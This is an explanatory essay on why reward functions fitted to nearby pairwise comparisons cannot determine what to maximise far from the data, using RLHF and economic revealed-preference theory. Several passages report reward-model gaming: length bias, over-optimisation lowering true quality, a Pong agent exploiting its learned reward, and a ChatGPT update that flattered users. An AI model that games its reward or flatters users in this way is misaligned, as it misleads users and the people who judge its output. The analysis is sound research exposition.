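# Why pairwise preferences gathered locally do not specify what to maximize globally

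## Comparisons, utility functions and what "local" means

A pairwise comparison records which of two options a person chose. People find such judgements easy to make. Someone who could not write a good poem, or say whether a poem deserves a 6 or a 7, can usually say which of two poems is better. Economists have long studied such choices, and AI developers now use large numbers of them to train language models.

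To turn comparisons into a goal, a planner (human or machine) needs a utility function, which is a rule that gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. The usual procedure is to fit this function to the comparisons and then search for the option with the highest number. People mostly compare options close to what people or models ordinarily produce, and these comparisons are called "local data". The search covers a far wider range. Local data often cannot determine where the maximum lies in that range, and whether they can depends on what else one is willing to assume.

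### From choices to scores

The standard bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose each answer to a question has a hidden score r. The model assumes that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

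The logistic function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting estimates the scores r from the recorded choices. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). A fitted gap of 2 in favour of the winner gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of zero gives 0.69, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction gives 2.13. A training program adjusts the scores to minimise the average loss, which is maximum likelihood estimation. In AI the scores come from a reward model, a program trained to predict people's comparisons by scoring outputs. Developers usually build one by replacing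 the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a single number.

The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 50 to the score of every answer to one prompt (the text a user types) leaves each gap unchanged, because (r(A) + 50) − (r(B) + 50) = r(A) − r(B). The predicted probabilities and the loss therefore stay the same, even if the added constant differs from prompt to prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers must either fix the zero point by convention or read the scores as purely relative. This ambiguity doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt scores highest, since the constant shifts all the answers equally. But nobody can read a high score as "good", only as "better than the other answers to this prompt".

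### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. Christiano and colleagues developed its modern form. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices while the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward, and new clips came from the agent's latest behaviour. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour.

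Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the method over to modern language models. The steps have changed little since OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes:

1. A model that has already learned from human-written examples produces several answers to each prompt.
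2. People compare the answers. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine at a time, which yields from 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.
3. The developers fit a reward model to the pairs.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

The model before step 4 is the reference policy (a "policy" is a rule that selects actions, in this case answers). Most of the answers in InstructGPT's comparison data came from models at that stage, and a smaller share came from models that had already gone through step 4. So the pipeline is designed to collect local data and then optimize.

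Step 4 does not maximize the reward alone. The usual objective is

expected reward − τ × KL(trained model ‖ reference policy)

where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, draw answers from the trained model, take for each the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is to give it than the reference policy was, and average. If the trained model always gives an answer that the reference policy gave half the time, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. If it always gives an answer that the reference policy gave once in a million tries, the divergence is 13.8. The number τ sets the price per unit. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the model near "the range where r is valid", meaning the kind of text on which the reward model had trained.

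Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimize that needs no further training. It draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The paper also shows that log n − (n − 1)/n, which much of the literature had treated as the exact KL divergence from the reference policy, is only an upper bound. This bound grows slowly, reaching about 6.6 at n = 2,048, the largest n in the experiments in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order does not affect which answer is chosen.

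### Three senses of "local"

Comparisons can be local in the space of options, for example when every answer in the data comes from the same reference policy and resembles the others in length, tone and subject. This sense of "local" matters most for language models.

Comparisons can also be local in time. A two-second clip shows behaviour whose consequences may come much later. A label also records a preference only as it was when the label was given. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that preferences drift during labelling and afterwards, while developers collect a label once and train on it repeatedly.

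A comparison can also be local to a context, such as a particular screen, a particular wording, or a pair of options shown without a third. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert cites work on human-computer interaction reporting that the way choices are displayed influences what people prefer. A data set that is broad in one sense can still be local in another. For example, it could cover answers of every length and still come entirely from paid contractors using one interface in one month.

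### An example with answer length

Suppose that every answer people compare has between 100 and 300 words, that the longer one wins, and, for simplicity, that only length matters. One utility function gives an answer a point for every 100 words, with no upper limit. Another does the same up to 400 words, then subtracts a point for every further 100.

| Length in words | Rises forever | Peaks at 400 |
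|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 |
| 600 | 6 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | −92 |

Both functions rank the longer answer higher in every recorded comparison. Even if people's choices are noisy and the longer answer only tends to win, the functions predict the same probability for every pair, because they are equal between 100 and 300 words. No number of further comparisons in that range would distinguish them. But over answers of up to 10,000 words, the first function has its maximum at 10,000 and the second at 400, and the second ranks the 10,000-word answer lowest.

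Comparing 300-word answers with 600-word ones would distinguish these two functions. The ever-rising function predicts that the longer answer wins 95% of the time, and the peaked one predicts 27%. But that test would not rule out a function that peaks at 700, and many more tests would not rule out one that peaks at 5,000. An assumption about the function's shape could rule them all out at once. If utility is assumed to be linear in length, comparisons between answers of just two lengths fix the slope, and the maximum at 10,000 follows from the assumption rather than from any data about answers that long.

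The disagreement also matters only if the optimizer can reach the region where the functions differ. Best-of-n from a reference policy that never writes more than 300 words picks the same answer under both. A KL penalty gives weaker protection. The best possible model under the penalized objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/τ). With τ = 10, the ever-rising function multiplies the odds of a 10,000-word answer relative to a 200-word one by about 18,000. If the reference policy wrote the long answer a million times less often than the short one, the trained model writes it only about 55 times less often. With τ = 1, the multiplier is e^98, so the penalty has almost no effect.

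Real reward models do favor longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) optimized a language model against a reward learned from human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or fragments of words). They compared answers of similar length from before and after optimization, and found that only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length. That share was 53% on a set of technical questions, so the effect of length varies a good deal with the data.

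Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the learned reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. This looks more like the peaked function than the ever-rising one, but a reward model's curve does not establish where people's own preference for length peaks. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found length bias across five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. Developers cannot simply subtract out the effect of length, because *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that part of the correlation reflects the fact that longer answers often contain more information.

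### Existence, identification, extrapolation

The length example assumed a utility function, but real people may not have one. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of numbers can match those preferences, because A's number would have to be greater than itself. For choices among gambles, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) guarantee a utility function whose expected value represents the preferences. Lambert thinks essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF. That may be right, though a single score can predict most choices tolerably well even when the axioms fail.

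The Bradley-Terry fitting procedure returns scores without any warning even when no utility function fits the comparisons. If people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three, the fit assigns all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. People also disagree with one another. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and where the remaining disagreement reflects taste rather than carelessness, it is unclear whose utility function the score represents. Two of the cases mainly concern whether a utility function exists at all: local trade-offs between goods that no utility function could have generated, and choices that change with the menu or the wording. Economists' revealed-preference tests address the same question by checking whether any utility function fits a record of purchases.

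A reward is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one answer possible. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved that if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and every pair of options has some chance of being compared, then the best-fitting reward equals the true one up to an additive constant. Not every pair needs to be compared, because chains of comparisons can link options that are never compared directly. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 88% of the time. But some chain has to reach the distant option, and in the length example none does. The reward in that example is only partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data would leave a set of answers possible.

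Liu and colleagues state that when a reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify only the weights that affect the difference between two compared answers. If no answer in the data contains a fabricated citation, the weight on fabricated citations could be anything. The cases where identification is the problem are those where distant choices are inferred from a record of purchases, where rankings depend on which answers the developers picked for comparison, and where people judge short clips or partly seen behaviour.

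Extrapolation concerns whether a particular model, fitted to finite data with a chosen architecture, accurately scores options unlike those it learned from. A model can extrapolate well by luck even when the data cannot identify the right scores, and badly even when more data would have identified them. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training on the game Pong, the reward model sometimes learned the value of not losing points but not the value of scoring them, and the agent learned to repeat the same volley endlessly. Inferring a person's attitude to large bets from one refused small bet also requires extrapolation. So does optimizing a learned reward more strongly, which can lower the true quality of the output while the score keeps rising. The ChatGPT update that flattered its users is another example. Maximizing a fixed goal over a very large set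 of outcomes is the extreme case, because a larger set is more likely to contain an option that the score overrates. Staying close to the data and choosing cautiously are attempts to act sensibly when neither identification nor extrapolation is assured.

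## Local trade-offs that fit no utility function

Suppose an economist knows, for every bundle of goods a consumer might hold, how much of one good the consumer would give up for a little more of another. Each trade-off is local because it concerns bundles that barely differ. With two goods, some utility function always fits these trade-offs, at least near any given bundle. With three or more goods there may be none, and then "the bundle with the highest utility" has no meaning, however many comparisons the economist collects. Economists call this the integrability problem because recovering a total from its rates of change is integration.

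### A loop of improvements

A person trades three goods: the quality of their record player (x), records (y) and money (z). A record is worth x units of money to them, so they pay more for records when they own a better player. But they place no value on the player itself. They start with a player of quality 1, one record and 2 units of money, and then make four trades.

| Trade | Player x | Records y | Money z | Gain in the person's own terms |
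|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Pay 0.9 for a record | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Accept 0.1 to swap to a player of quality 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Give back a record for 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Accept 0.1 to swap back to quality 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |

The gains add up to 0.5, yet the person ends up with exactly what they started with. Their preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. A trading partner could profit from this by charging 0.99 for the record, buying it back for 0.51 and paying 0.01 for each swap of players. Each trade looks to the person like a gain of 0.01, but they lose 0.46 each time around the cycle.

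Menus and wording can also make choices cycle, but this person's valuations depend only on what they hold. Their two attitudes are each unremarkable, but together they produce the cycle. Someone with the utility function xy + z would also pay x for a record, but would value each unit of player quality at y, the number of records they own. With two records, they would want at least 1 unit of money, not 0.1, to accept the worse player.

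### The condition on marginal values

Write F for the marginal values of the three goods at a given bundle. In the example F = (0, x, 1). Choices reveal only the ratios between these numbers, so multiplying all three by the same positive number changes nothing. A utility function u therefore fits if ∇u = λF, where ∇u lists the rates at which u rises with each good and λ is a positive number that may vary from bundle to bundle. Mathematicians call λ an integrating factor. For smooth trade-offs among three goods, such a u exists near every bundle exactly when, at every bundle,

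F · curl F = 0

The curl measures how strongly F circulates around tiny loops:

curl F = (∂F_z/∂y − ∂F_y/∂z, ∂F_x/∂z − ∂F_z/∂x, ∂F_y/∂x − ∂F_x/∂y)

The condition is necessary because a gradient has zero curl. If λF is a gradient, then ∇λ × F + λ curl F = 0. The first term is perpendicular to F, so taking the dot product with F leaves λ(F · curl F) = 0. The converse is Frobenius's theorem, known since the 19th century. For the record owner, curl F = (0, 0, 1) and F · curl F = 1 at every bundle, so the condition fails everywhere. For xy + z, F = (y, x, 1) and the curl is zero, so the condition holds. With more than three goods, the condition must hold for every set of three.

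With two goods, F lies in the plane of those goods and its curl points straight out of that plane, so F · curl F is always zero. Geometrically, each bundle of two goods has a single line along which small exchanges leave the person indifferent. Following these lines from bundle to bundle traces out indifference curves, and numbering the curves in order of preference gives a utility function. For example, F = (2y, x) is not a gradient, but multiplying it by x gives (2xy, x²), the gradient of x²y.

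With three goods, the exchanges that leave the person indifferent form a small flat tile at each bundle, and these tiles need not join into surfaces. The record owner's tiles tilt as x changes. Suppose this person trades players and records in a loop, taking or paying just enough money at each step to stay indifferent. They end with the same players and records they started with but a different amount of money, much as a driver circling a parking ramp ends up on a different floor.

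Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, proved that with two goods no ever-improving loop exists anywhere, if neither good has a negative value and at least one always has a positive value. With three or more goods, an arbitrarily small change can turn trade-offs that pass the condition into trade-offs that fail it. The condition requires one independent equation for three goods, 36 for ten and 4,851 for a hundred. Hosoya adds that a strong assumption is not necessarily a bad one. That seems right, because mathematical rarity is little evidence about psychology, and someone who considers what a record player is for may come close to satisfying the condition.

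### From Antonelli to Hurwicz and Uzawa

The Italian engineer Giovanni Battista Antonelli was probably the first to pose the problem, in a privately circulated monograph of 1886, according to HET Website's *Giovanni Battista Antonelli*. His condition is a symmetry between the values of x and y, measured in units of z. When a person gets a little more y and gives up just enough z to stay indifferent, the value of x must change by exactly as much as the value of y would if they had instead got that much more x on the same terms. The record owner's preferences violate this condition because a better player raises what they would pay for a record, but more records don't raise what they would pay for a player.

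The monograph stayed obscure until the 1940s. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had probably read it by 1891 but did not cite it. Pareto's own manual appeared in 1906 and based the theory of the consumer on indifference curves, because nobody could measure utility directly. The mathematician Vito Volterra reviewed the manual, mostly warmly, in *L'economia matematica ed il nuovo manuale del prof. Pareto* (1906). He noted that for two goods, infinitely many functions fit the same indifference curves, so observation cannot single out the true utility. He thought the manual should have examined the step to three or more goods more closely, since an expression with three or more terms may have no integrating factor. He knew that Pareto had examined the matter in an earlier article, and regretted that the manual left it out. The difficulty disappears, he added, when the marginal value of each good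 depends only on the amount of that good, because utility is then a sum of separate terms. Pareto had emphasised this case.

Historians have accused Pareto, in his earlier work, of imposing a condition on two goods, where none is needed. Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, defends him by distinguishing two conditions. If marginal utilities are measurable quantities, adding them up must give the same total along every path between the same two bundles, so the curl must be zero. If only the ordering of bundles matters, F · curl F = 0 is enough. The two-good field (2y, x) satisfies only the weaker condition.

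Pareto replied to Volterra later in 1906 with a theory of "open cycles", in which total utility depends on the order in which a person consumes the goods. For example, soup followed by dessert may please more than dessert followed by soup. Pareto claimed that if the order affects total utility but not marginal utilities, then utility is measurable, up to a choice of zero and unit. Scapparone (2009), in *Order of consumption and measurability of utility*, found that the 1906 proof is wrong because it tacitly assumes that the order makes no difference. The proof in the French edition of the manual (1909) is correct but incomplete. Montesano (2006), in *The Paretian Theory of Ophelimity in Closed and Open Cycles*, concludes that Pareto had little interest in the integrability conditions and wanted to measure marginal utilities. Pareto's reply doesn't really answer the objection, since the record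 owner can complete the loop without consuming anything.

In *The problem of integrability in utility theory* (1950), as Hosoya recounts it, Paul Samuelson described a consumer who is indifferent between bundles A and B, between B and C, and between C and a scaled-down copy of A. This consumer would accept three exchanges in turn and end up with less of everything. Samuelson called such a person "easily cheated". The mathematician Jean Ville had already stated the requirement in behavioural terms in 1946, saying that there must be no closed path along which every step is an improvement. Hurwicz and Richter proved in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory* (1979) that this condition is equivalent to Antonelli's symmetry.

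Checking bundles two at a time can miss such loops. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that a person who chooses A when B is affordable never chooses B when A is affordable. In 1960 David Gale produced a rule for spending money that always satisfies this axiom but maximizes no utility function. *On Gale's Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory* (2022) explains that Gale's proof was not quite complete but still credits him with the discovery. Economists have stronger tests that look for longer chains in finite records of purchases.

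Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa (1971) started from demand, meaning what a consumer buys at every combination of prices and income, because demand is easier to observe than marginal values. Border (2003), in *The "Integrability Problem"*, sets out their theorem. Let ξ_i be the amount of good i that the consumer buys, p_j the price of good j, and m income. Define

σ_ij = ∂ξ_i/∂p_j + ξ_j ∂ξ_i/∂m

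This number, the Slutsky term, is the effect of a rise in the price of good j on purchases of good i when the consumer also receives just enough money to still afford the old bundle. If the consumer spends the whole budget, and demand is differentiable with a bounded response to income, two further conditions guarantee a utility function. The first is symmetry, σ_ij = σ_ji, which means that the compensated effect of the price of tea on purchases of coffee equals that of the price of coffee on purchases of tea. The second is negative semidefiniteness, which implies, among other things, that a compensated rise in a good's price never increases purchases of it.

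The theorem works by calculating how much income the consumer would need at each set of prices to stay equally well off. The income needed at one fixed set of prices can then serve as the utility number. Symmetry ensures that the answer doesn't depend on the route from one set of prices to another. For example, someone who always spends 40% of their income on x and the rest on y maximizes x^0.4 y^0.6. The theorem defines utility only on bundles that the consumer would buy at some prices and income, and it requires knowing demand at all prices and incomes.

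It is hard to establish whether real consumers satisfy symmetry. Many older tests assumed a particular formula for demand, so a failure could mean either that people were inconsistent or that the formula was wrong. *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry* (Kono, 2025) shows that data from surveys that observe each person only once are always compatible with a symmetric average Slutsky matrix, though symmetry becomes testable if one bounds how strongly demand responds to income. *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry* (Gunsilius and Sithole, 2025) derives a test from the full distribution of demand across people instead of its average, refuting a conjecture that no general test was possible. There is reason to expect some failures, because the Hurwicz–Uzawa conditions generally fail for people whose tastes change over time, as *On Integrability and Changing Tastes* (Kannai, Selden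 and Wei, 2015) notes.

### Why nearby comparisons hardly reveal the loop

If the record owner's loop is shrunk to a change of h in both records and player quality, the person gains hx by getting h records at quality x and loses only h(x − h) by giving them back at quality x − h. The total gain available from one lap is therefore h². More generally, for any three goods, one of which serves as money with a marginal value of 1, the gain from a small lap is about h² times F · curl F. The value of the records that change hands shrinks only in proportion to h, so the inconsistency fades much faster than the preferences themselves.

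Noise makes the inconsistency around a small loop hard to detect. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with one unit of money worth one point of score. If a utility function existed, the four score gaps around a loop would add up to zero. Here they add up to h². When the gaps are small, n comparisons measure one gap with a standard error of about 2/√n, so the sum of four has a standard error of about 4/√n. Detecting h² at two standard errors therefore takes roughly 256/h⁴ comparisons in total. A loop with h = 1 needs about 256. A loop with h = 0.1 needs about 2.6 million, although 1,600 comparisons are enough to show by the same standard that a tenth of a record is worth something to the person.

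An economist with a realistic amount of local data would therefore find that a utility function fits very well. Near one record, the function z + x(y − 1) fits because it values a record at exactly x, as the person does, and a unit of player quality at y − 1, which is close to zero there. A second economist, with data from people who own about 11 records, would fit z + x(y − 11) equally well. The two functions contradict each other at six records, where the first values a unit of player quality at 5 units of money and the second at −5, while the person values it at zero.

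Better statistics cannot settle which function to extend, because neither is a local view of a true utility function. Even if the person is making a mistake that a planner should correct, the trade-offs don't determine the correction. The planner could keep the person's valuation of records and assign the player a value too, which leads to xy + z. Or the planner could keep the player's value at zero and fix the value of a record at 1, which leads to y + z. Both functions are consistent, but they recommend very different purchases.

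### Improving forever without arriving

A consumer might have no utility function and instead keep switching to bundles they prefer. Deissenberg (1992), in *Limit cycles in local preference optimization*, studied a consumer who does not know the best affordable bundle and moves continuously in some preferred direction. The search is guaranteed to reach the optimum only if the consumer's preferences are transitive, or if the consumer always follows the exact direction of fastest improvement. Otherwise the consumer may end up in a limit cycle, a closed path that nearby paths approach.

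For example, with three goods, the bundles that cost exactly the consumer's budget form a plane. Let X and Y be coordinates in that plane, measured from the best bundle, and let the marginal values of moving in the two directions be (−X − Y, X − Y). At the point (1, 0) these values are (−1, 1), so the consumer equally welcomes a move towards the centre and a counterclockwise move. The same is true everywhere on the circle through that point centred on the best bundle. A consumer who keeps moving counterclockwise around it improves at every moment but never gets closer to the best bundle. If the path also bends slightly outwards inside the circle and slightly inwards outside it, the circle becomes a limit cycle. Even a consumer who starts very close to the best bundle then spirals away from it while improving at every moment.

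Transitivity prevents this because smooth, transitive preferences have a utility function, which rules out improving loops. Hosoya gives a more exact version for consumers with a single stopping point at each budget. Under every way of improving, paths that start near that point or stay within a closed, bounded region of positive bundles lead to it if and only if the trade-offs satisfy two conditions. The first is Ville's ban on improving loops. The second, which is related to the weak axiom but weaker, requires that if a consumer at A would welcome a small move directly away from B, then at B they would welcome a small move towards A.

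The second condition is necessary because a stopping point can be a bad bundle. Suppose a consumer values each of two goods in proportion to how much of it they already have, giving the utility function ½(x² + y²). Both goods cost 1 and the budget is 2. At (1, 1) the consumer's trade-off matches the prices, so no small exchange raises utility to first order. But (1, 1) has a utility of 1, the lowest on the budget line, while (1.5, 0.5) has a utility of 1.25. Hosoya leaves open whether every consumer who violates Ville's condition could follow a loop of improvements while always spending the whole budget, as the consumer in the circular example does.

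Following the steepest direction can lead a consumer to the optimum even when no utility function exists. If the consumer satisfies the weak axiom, then from any other affordable bundle, a step straight towards the optimum is an improvement. Within the budget plane, the steepest direction is less than 90 degrees from every improving direction, including the one straight towards the optimum, so following it always reduces the distance to the optimum. In the circular example, the steepest path spirals inwards, and each full turn cuts the distance by a factor of about 535. But the consumer has to know the steepest direction, and a pairwise comparison between the current bundle and a nearby one shows only whether that move is an improvement.

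## What a record of choices says about a distant choice

Suppose a person's choices are consistent, so that some utility function fits them. An economist has a finite list of what this person bought and at what prices, and wants to predict what they would buy on a budget that is not on the list. Consistency alone can usefully narrow the prediction when the new budget is close to the old ones, but it usually allows any answer when the new budget is far from them.

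### From purchases to a utility function

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building consumer theory on observed purchases, an approach economists call revealed preference. Someone who buys bundle A when they could have afforded B reveals that they like A at least as much as B. If B would have left them with money to spare, they like A more, assuming they always have a use for more money.

Samuelson's weak axiom forbids contradictions between two purchases, and the economist Hendrik Houthakker extended it in 1950 to chains of any length. Economists now mostly use the generalized axiom of revealed preference. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) describes this axiom as forbidding any cycle of revealed preferences with at least one strict step. The axiom allows cycles of ties, but a record breaks it if, for example, A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and C is strictly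 better than A.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this axiom is all that consistency requires. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) put it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a record could have come from someone maximizing a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies the axiom. Afriat's method also constructs such a function. Let b_k be the bundle that the person bought at prices p_k. The economist looks for numbers v_k and positive numbers λ_k such that, for every pair of purchases j and k,

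v_j ≤ v_k + λ_k p_k · (b_j − b_k)

Here v_k is the utility of bundle k, λ_k is the value of an extra unit of money at the time of purchase k, and p_k · (b_j − b_k) is how much more bundle j would have cost than bundle k at that time. So bundle j may be better than bundle k, but not by more than the extra money was worth. Linear programming either finds such numbers or establishes that none exist. The utility function is then

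u(b) = the smallest, over all k, of v_k + λ_k p_k · (b − b_k)

At bundle j, the inequalities make the term for purchase j the smallest, and it equals v_j. For any other bundle the person could have afforded at that time, this term is at most v_j, so no such bundle has higher utility. *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets* (Forges and Minelli, 2006) extends the construction to budgets without straight edges, such as those with quantity discounts.

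A function built this way is always concave, meaning roughly that extra units never become more valuable as the person gets more of them. With ordinary budgets, whenever some increasing utility function fits a finite record, a concave one fits too, so the record can't show whether the person's utility is really concave. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, trace this to the fact that a purchase doesn't show whether the person would have been equally happy with something else.

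### Two purchases and a third budget

A person with an income of 10 buys 6 units of one good and 2 of another, written (6, 2), when the prices are (1, 2). With the same income, they buy (2, 6) when the prices are (2, 1). Each bundle would have cost 14 at the other's prices, so the person never chose between them and the record is consistent.

What would they buy at prices (1, 1) with an income of 8? Say they buy a units of the first good and 8 − a of the second. Both earlier bundles cost exactly 8 at these prices, so the person reveals that the new bundle is at least as good as either. To avoid a contradiction, the new bundle must not have cost less than 10 at either set of old prices:

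- At prices (1, 2), it costs a + 2(8 − a) = 16 − a. This is at least 10 only if a ≤ 6.
- At prices (2, 1), it costs 2a + (8 − a) = 8 + a. This is at least 10 only if a ≥ 2.

The person therefore buys between 2 and 6 units of the first good. The budget alone allows 0 to 8, so two purchases have halved the range. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to use Afriat's conditions to recover preferences and forecast purchases in this way, without assuming a formula for utility or demand.

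If the income rises to 1,000, the new bundle is (a, 1,000 − a), which costs 2,000 − a at prices (1, 2) and 1,000 + a at prices (2, 1). Both costs are at least 1,000 whatever a is, and the person had only 10 to spend, so they never had the chance to turn this bundle down. Every division of the 1,000 is therefore consistent with the record.

The limits actually disappear long before that:

| Income at prices (1, 1) | Consistent amounts of the first good |
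|---|---|
| 7 | 0 to 7 (no limit) |
| 8 | 2 to 6 |
| 9 | 1 to 8 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 (no limit) |
| 1,000 | 0 to 1,000 (no limit) |

With an income of 7, the person can't afford either of the earlier bundles, so nothing they buy can contradict the earlier purchases. With an income of 10 or more, every new bundle costs at least 10 at both sets of old prices.

More data would tighten the limits for nearby budgets. *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (Blundell, Browning and Crawford, 2008) combines revealed preference with estimated Engel curves, which describe how purchases change with income at fixed prices. These curves help because the economist can look up a bundle that costs exactly what the new budget allows, as both bundles do in the example at an income of 8. But estimating them requires data on people with the relevant incomes.

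The same difficulty arises for groups of people. *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models* (2019) derives limits on the share of people who would buy an item at a price and income not in the data. Suppose 30% of people with an income of 100 buy a ticket that costs 20. If tastes don't vary with income, at least 30% of people with an income of 90 would buy it for 10, because buying still leaves them 80, while not buying leaves 90 instead of 100. The lower limit is zero when the data contain no budget that is comparable in this way, as for people with an income of 1,000 when everyone in the data had less.

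### Three functions that fit the same purchases

Afriat's construction returns a utility function for the two purchases, and an economist could use it to predict the purchase at an income of 1,000. But the construction leaves the λs partly free. Setting v₁ = v₂ = 10 satisfies the inequalities for any positive λ₁ and λ₂, because each bundle would have cost 4 more than the other at the other's prices. With x and y as the amounts of the two goods, three choices of λ give:

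| λ₁, λ₂ | Utility | First good at income 8 | First good at income 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y | 4 | 500 |
| 1, 3 | the smaller of x + 2y and 6x + 3y − 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | the smaller of 3x + 6y − 20 and 2x + y | 5 | 1,000 |

All three functions are continuous, increasing and concave, and all fit both purchases. Their predictions differ by at most 2 units on the nearby budget, but by as much as the budget allows on the distant one. An economist who ran the procedure once would see only one of these predictions, with no sign that it depended on an arbitrary choice of λ.

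Technical conditions can guarantee that a prediction exists without making it unique. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) studies which choices convex preferences can explain when budgets can have any shape, and constructs utility functions that are upper semicontinuous. This means that as bundles get closer to a given bundle, their utilities cannot approach a level higher than that bundle's own. Such a function has a maximum on every closed and bounded set of bundles, which makes it useful for predicting new choices. But two such functions can reach their maxima at different bundles in the same set.

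### When accumulating choices recover a preference

Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1978 that, under certain conditions, any sequence of preferences that fits a record of a person's purchases converges to the person's true preference as the record grows without limit. *Preference Identification* (2018), an earlier version of the paper by Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, summarises these conditions. The person's demand must come from a preference and must be "income Lipschitzian", which means that a small change in income changes purchases by at most a fixed multiple of it. Demand must also satisfy a boundary condition on extreme prices. Finally, each set of observations must include the previous one, and together the sets must come arbitrarily close to every combination of prices and income.

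Chambers and colleagues proved a similar theorem for pairwise comparisons. They assume that preferences are complete (the person can rank any two options) and continuous (a strict preference survives small enough changes to both options). Preferences need not be transitive. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The set of options is locally compact, separable and completely metrizable. This is a mild technical requirement, which bundles with positive amounts of each good satisfy.
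2. The preferences that the economist considers possible form a closed set, and all of them are locally strict.
3. The compared options are dense in the whole set, meaning that some of them lie arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the person eventually compares every pair of them.

If some preference in the set fits the choices at every stage, then all the ways of fitting them converge to a single preference. If the person's true preference is in the set, they converge to that preference.

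A preference is locally strict if, whenever A is at least as good as B, there are options A′ and B′, arbitrarily close to A and B respectively, such that A′ is strictly better than B′. This rules out whole regions of indifference. Without some such restriction the data would be useless, because a person who is indifferent between all options could make any choices. "Local" here refers to small changes around each option, not to where the data were gathered.

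The set of possible preferences is closed if preferences in it can't converge to one outside it. To see why this matters, suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the person prefers larger numbers. They compare more and more numbers, but never 0. If the smallest number compared so far is 0.01, their choices also fit a utility function that equals 1 at option 0, falls to 0 at option 0.005, and rises back to 1 at option 1. This function ranks option 0 as high as option 1. Comparisons with smaller numbers rule it out, but a similar function with its lowest point even closer to option 0 still fits. The economist therefore never learns that 0 is the worst option, even though the comparisons are dense.

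Assuming that more is better rules out such rivals. Chambers and colleagues show that condition 2 holds for bundles of goods if every possible preference satisfies a weak form of transitivity and ranks a bundle strictly above any other that has less of every good.

They also allow for mistakes. The person must choose the better option more than half the time, and the economist picks the preference that disagrees with the fewest choices. In place of condition 3, random draws must have some chance of producing options from every part of the set, and ties must have probability zero.

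Local data break the density condition. Compare these two utility functions:

- the smallest of x + 2y, 2x + y and 20 + 0.2x + 0.1y
- the smallest of x + 2y, 2x + y and 20 + 0.1x + 0.2y

For any bundle with at most 13 units in total, one of the first two terms is at most 19.5, while the third is at least 20. The functions are therefore identical on all such bundles. As in the answer-length example, comparisons among these bundles cannot tell the functions apart; only comparisons involving larger bundles could. At prices (1, 1) and an income of 1,000, maximizing the first function means spending everything on the first good, while maximizing the second means spending everything on the second good. The functions differ in this way even though both are continuous, increasing and concave, and both preferences are locally strict.

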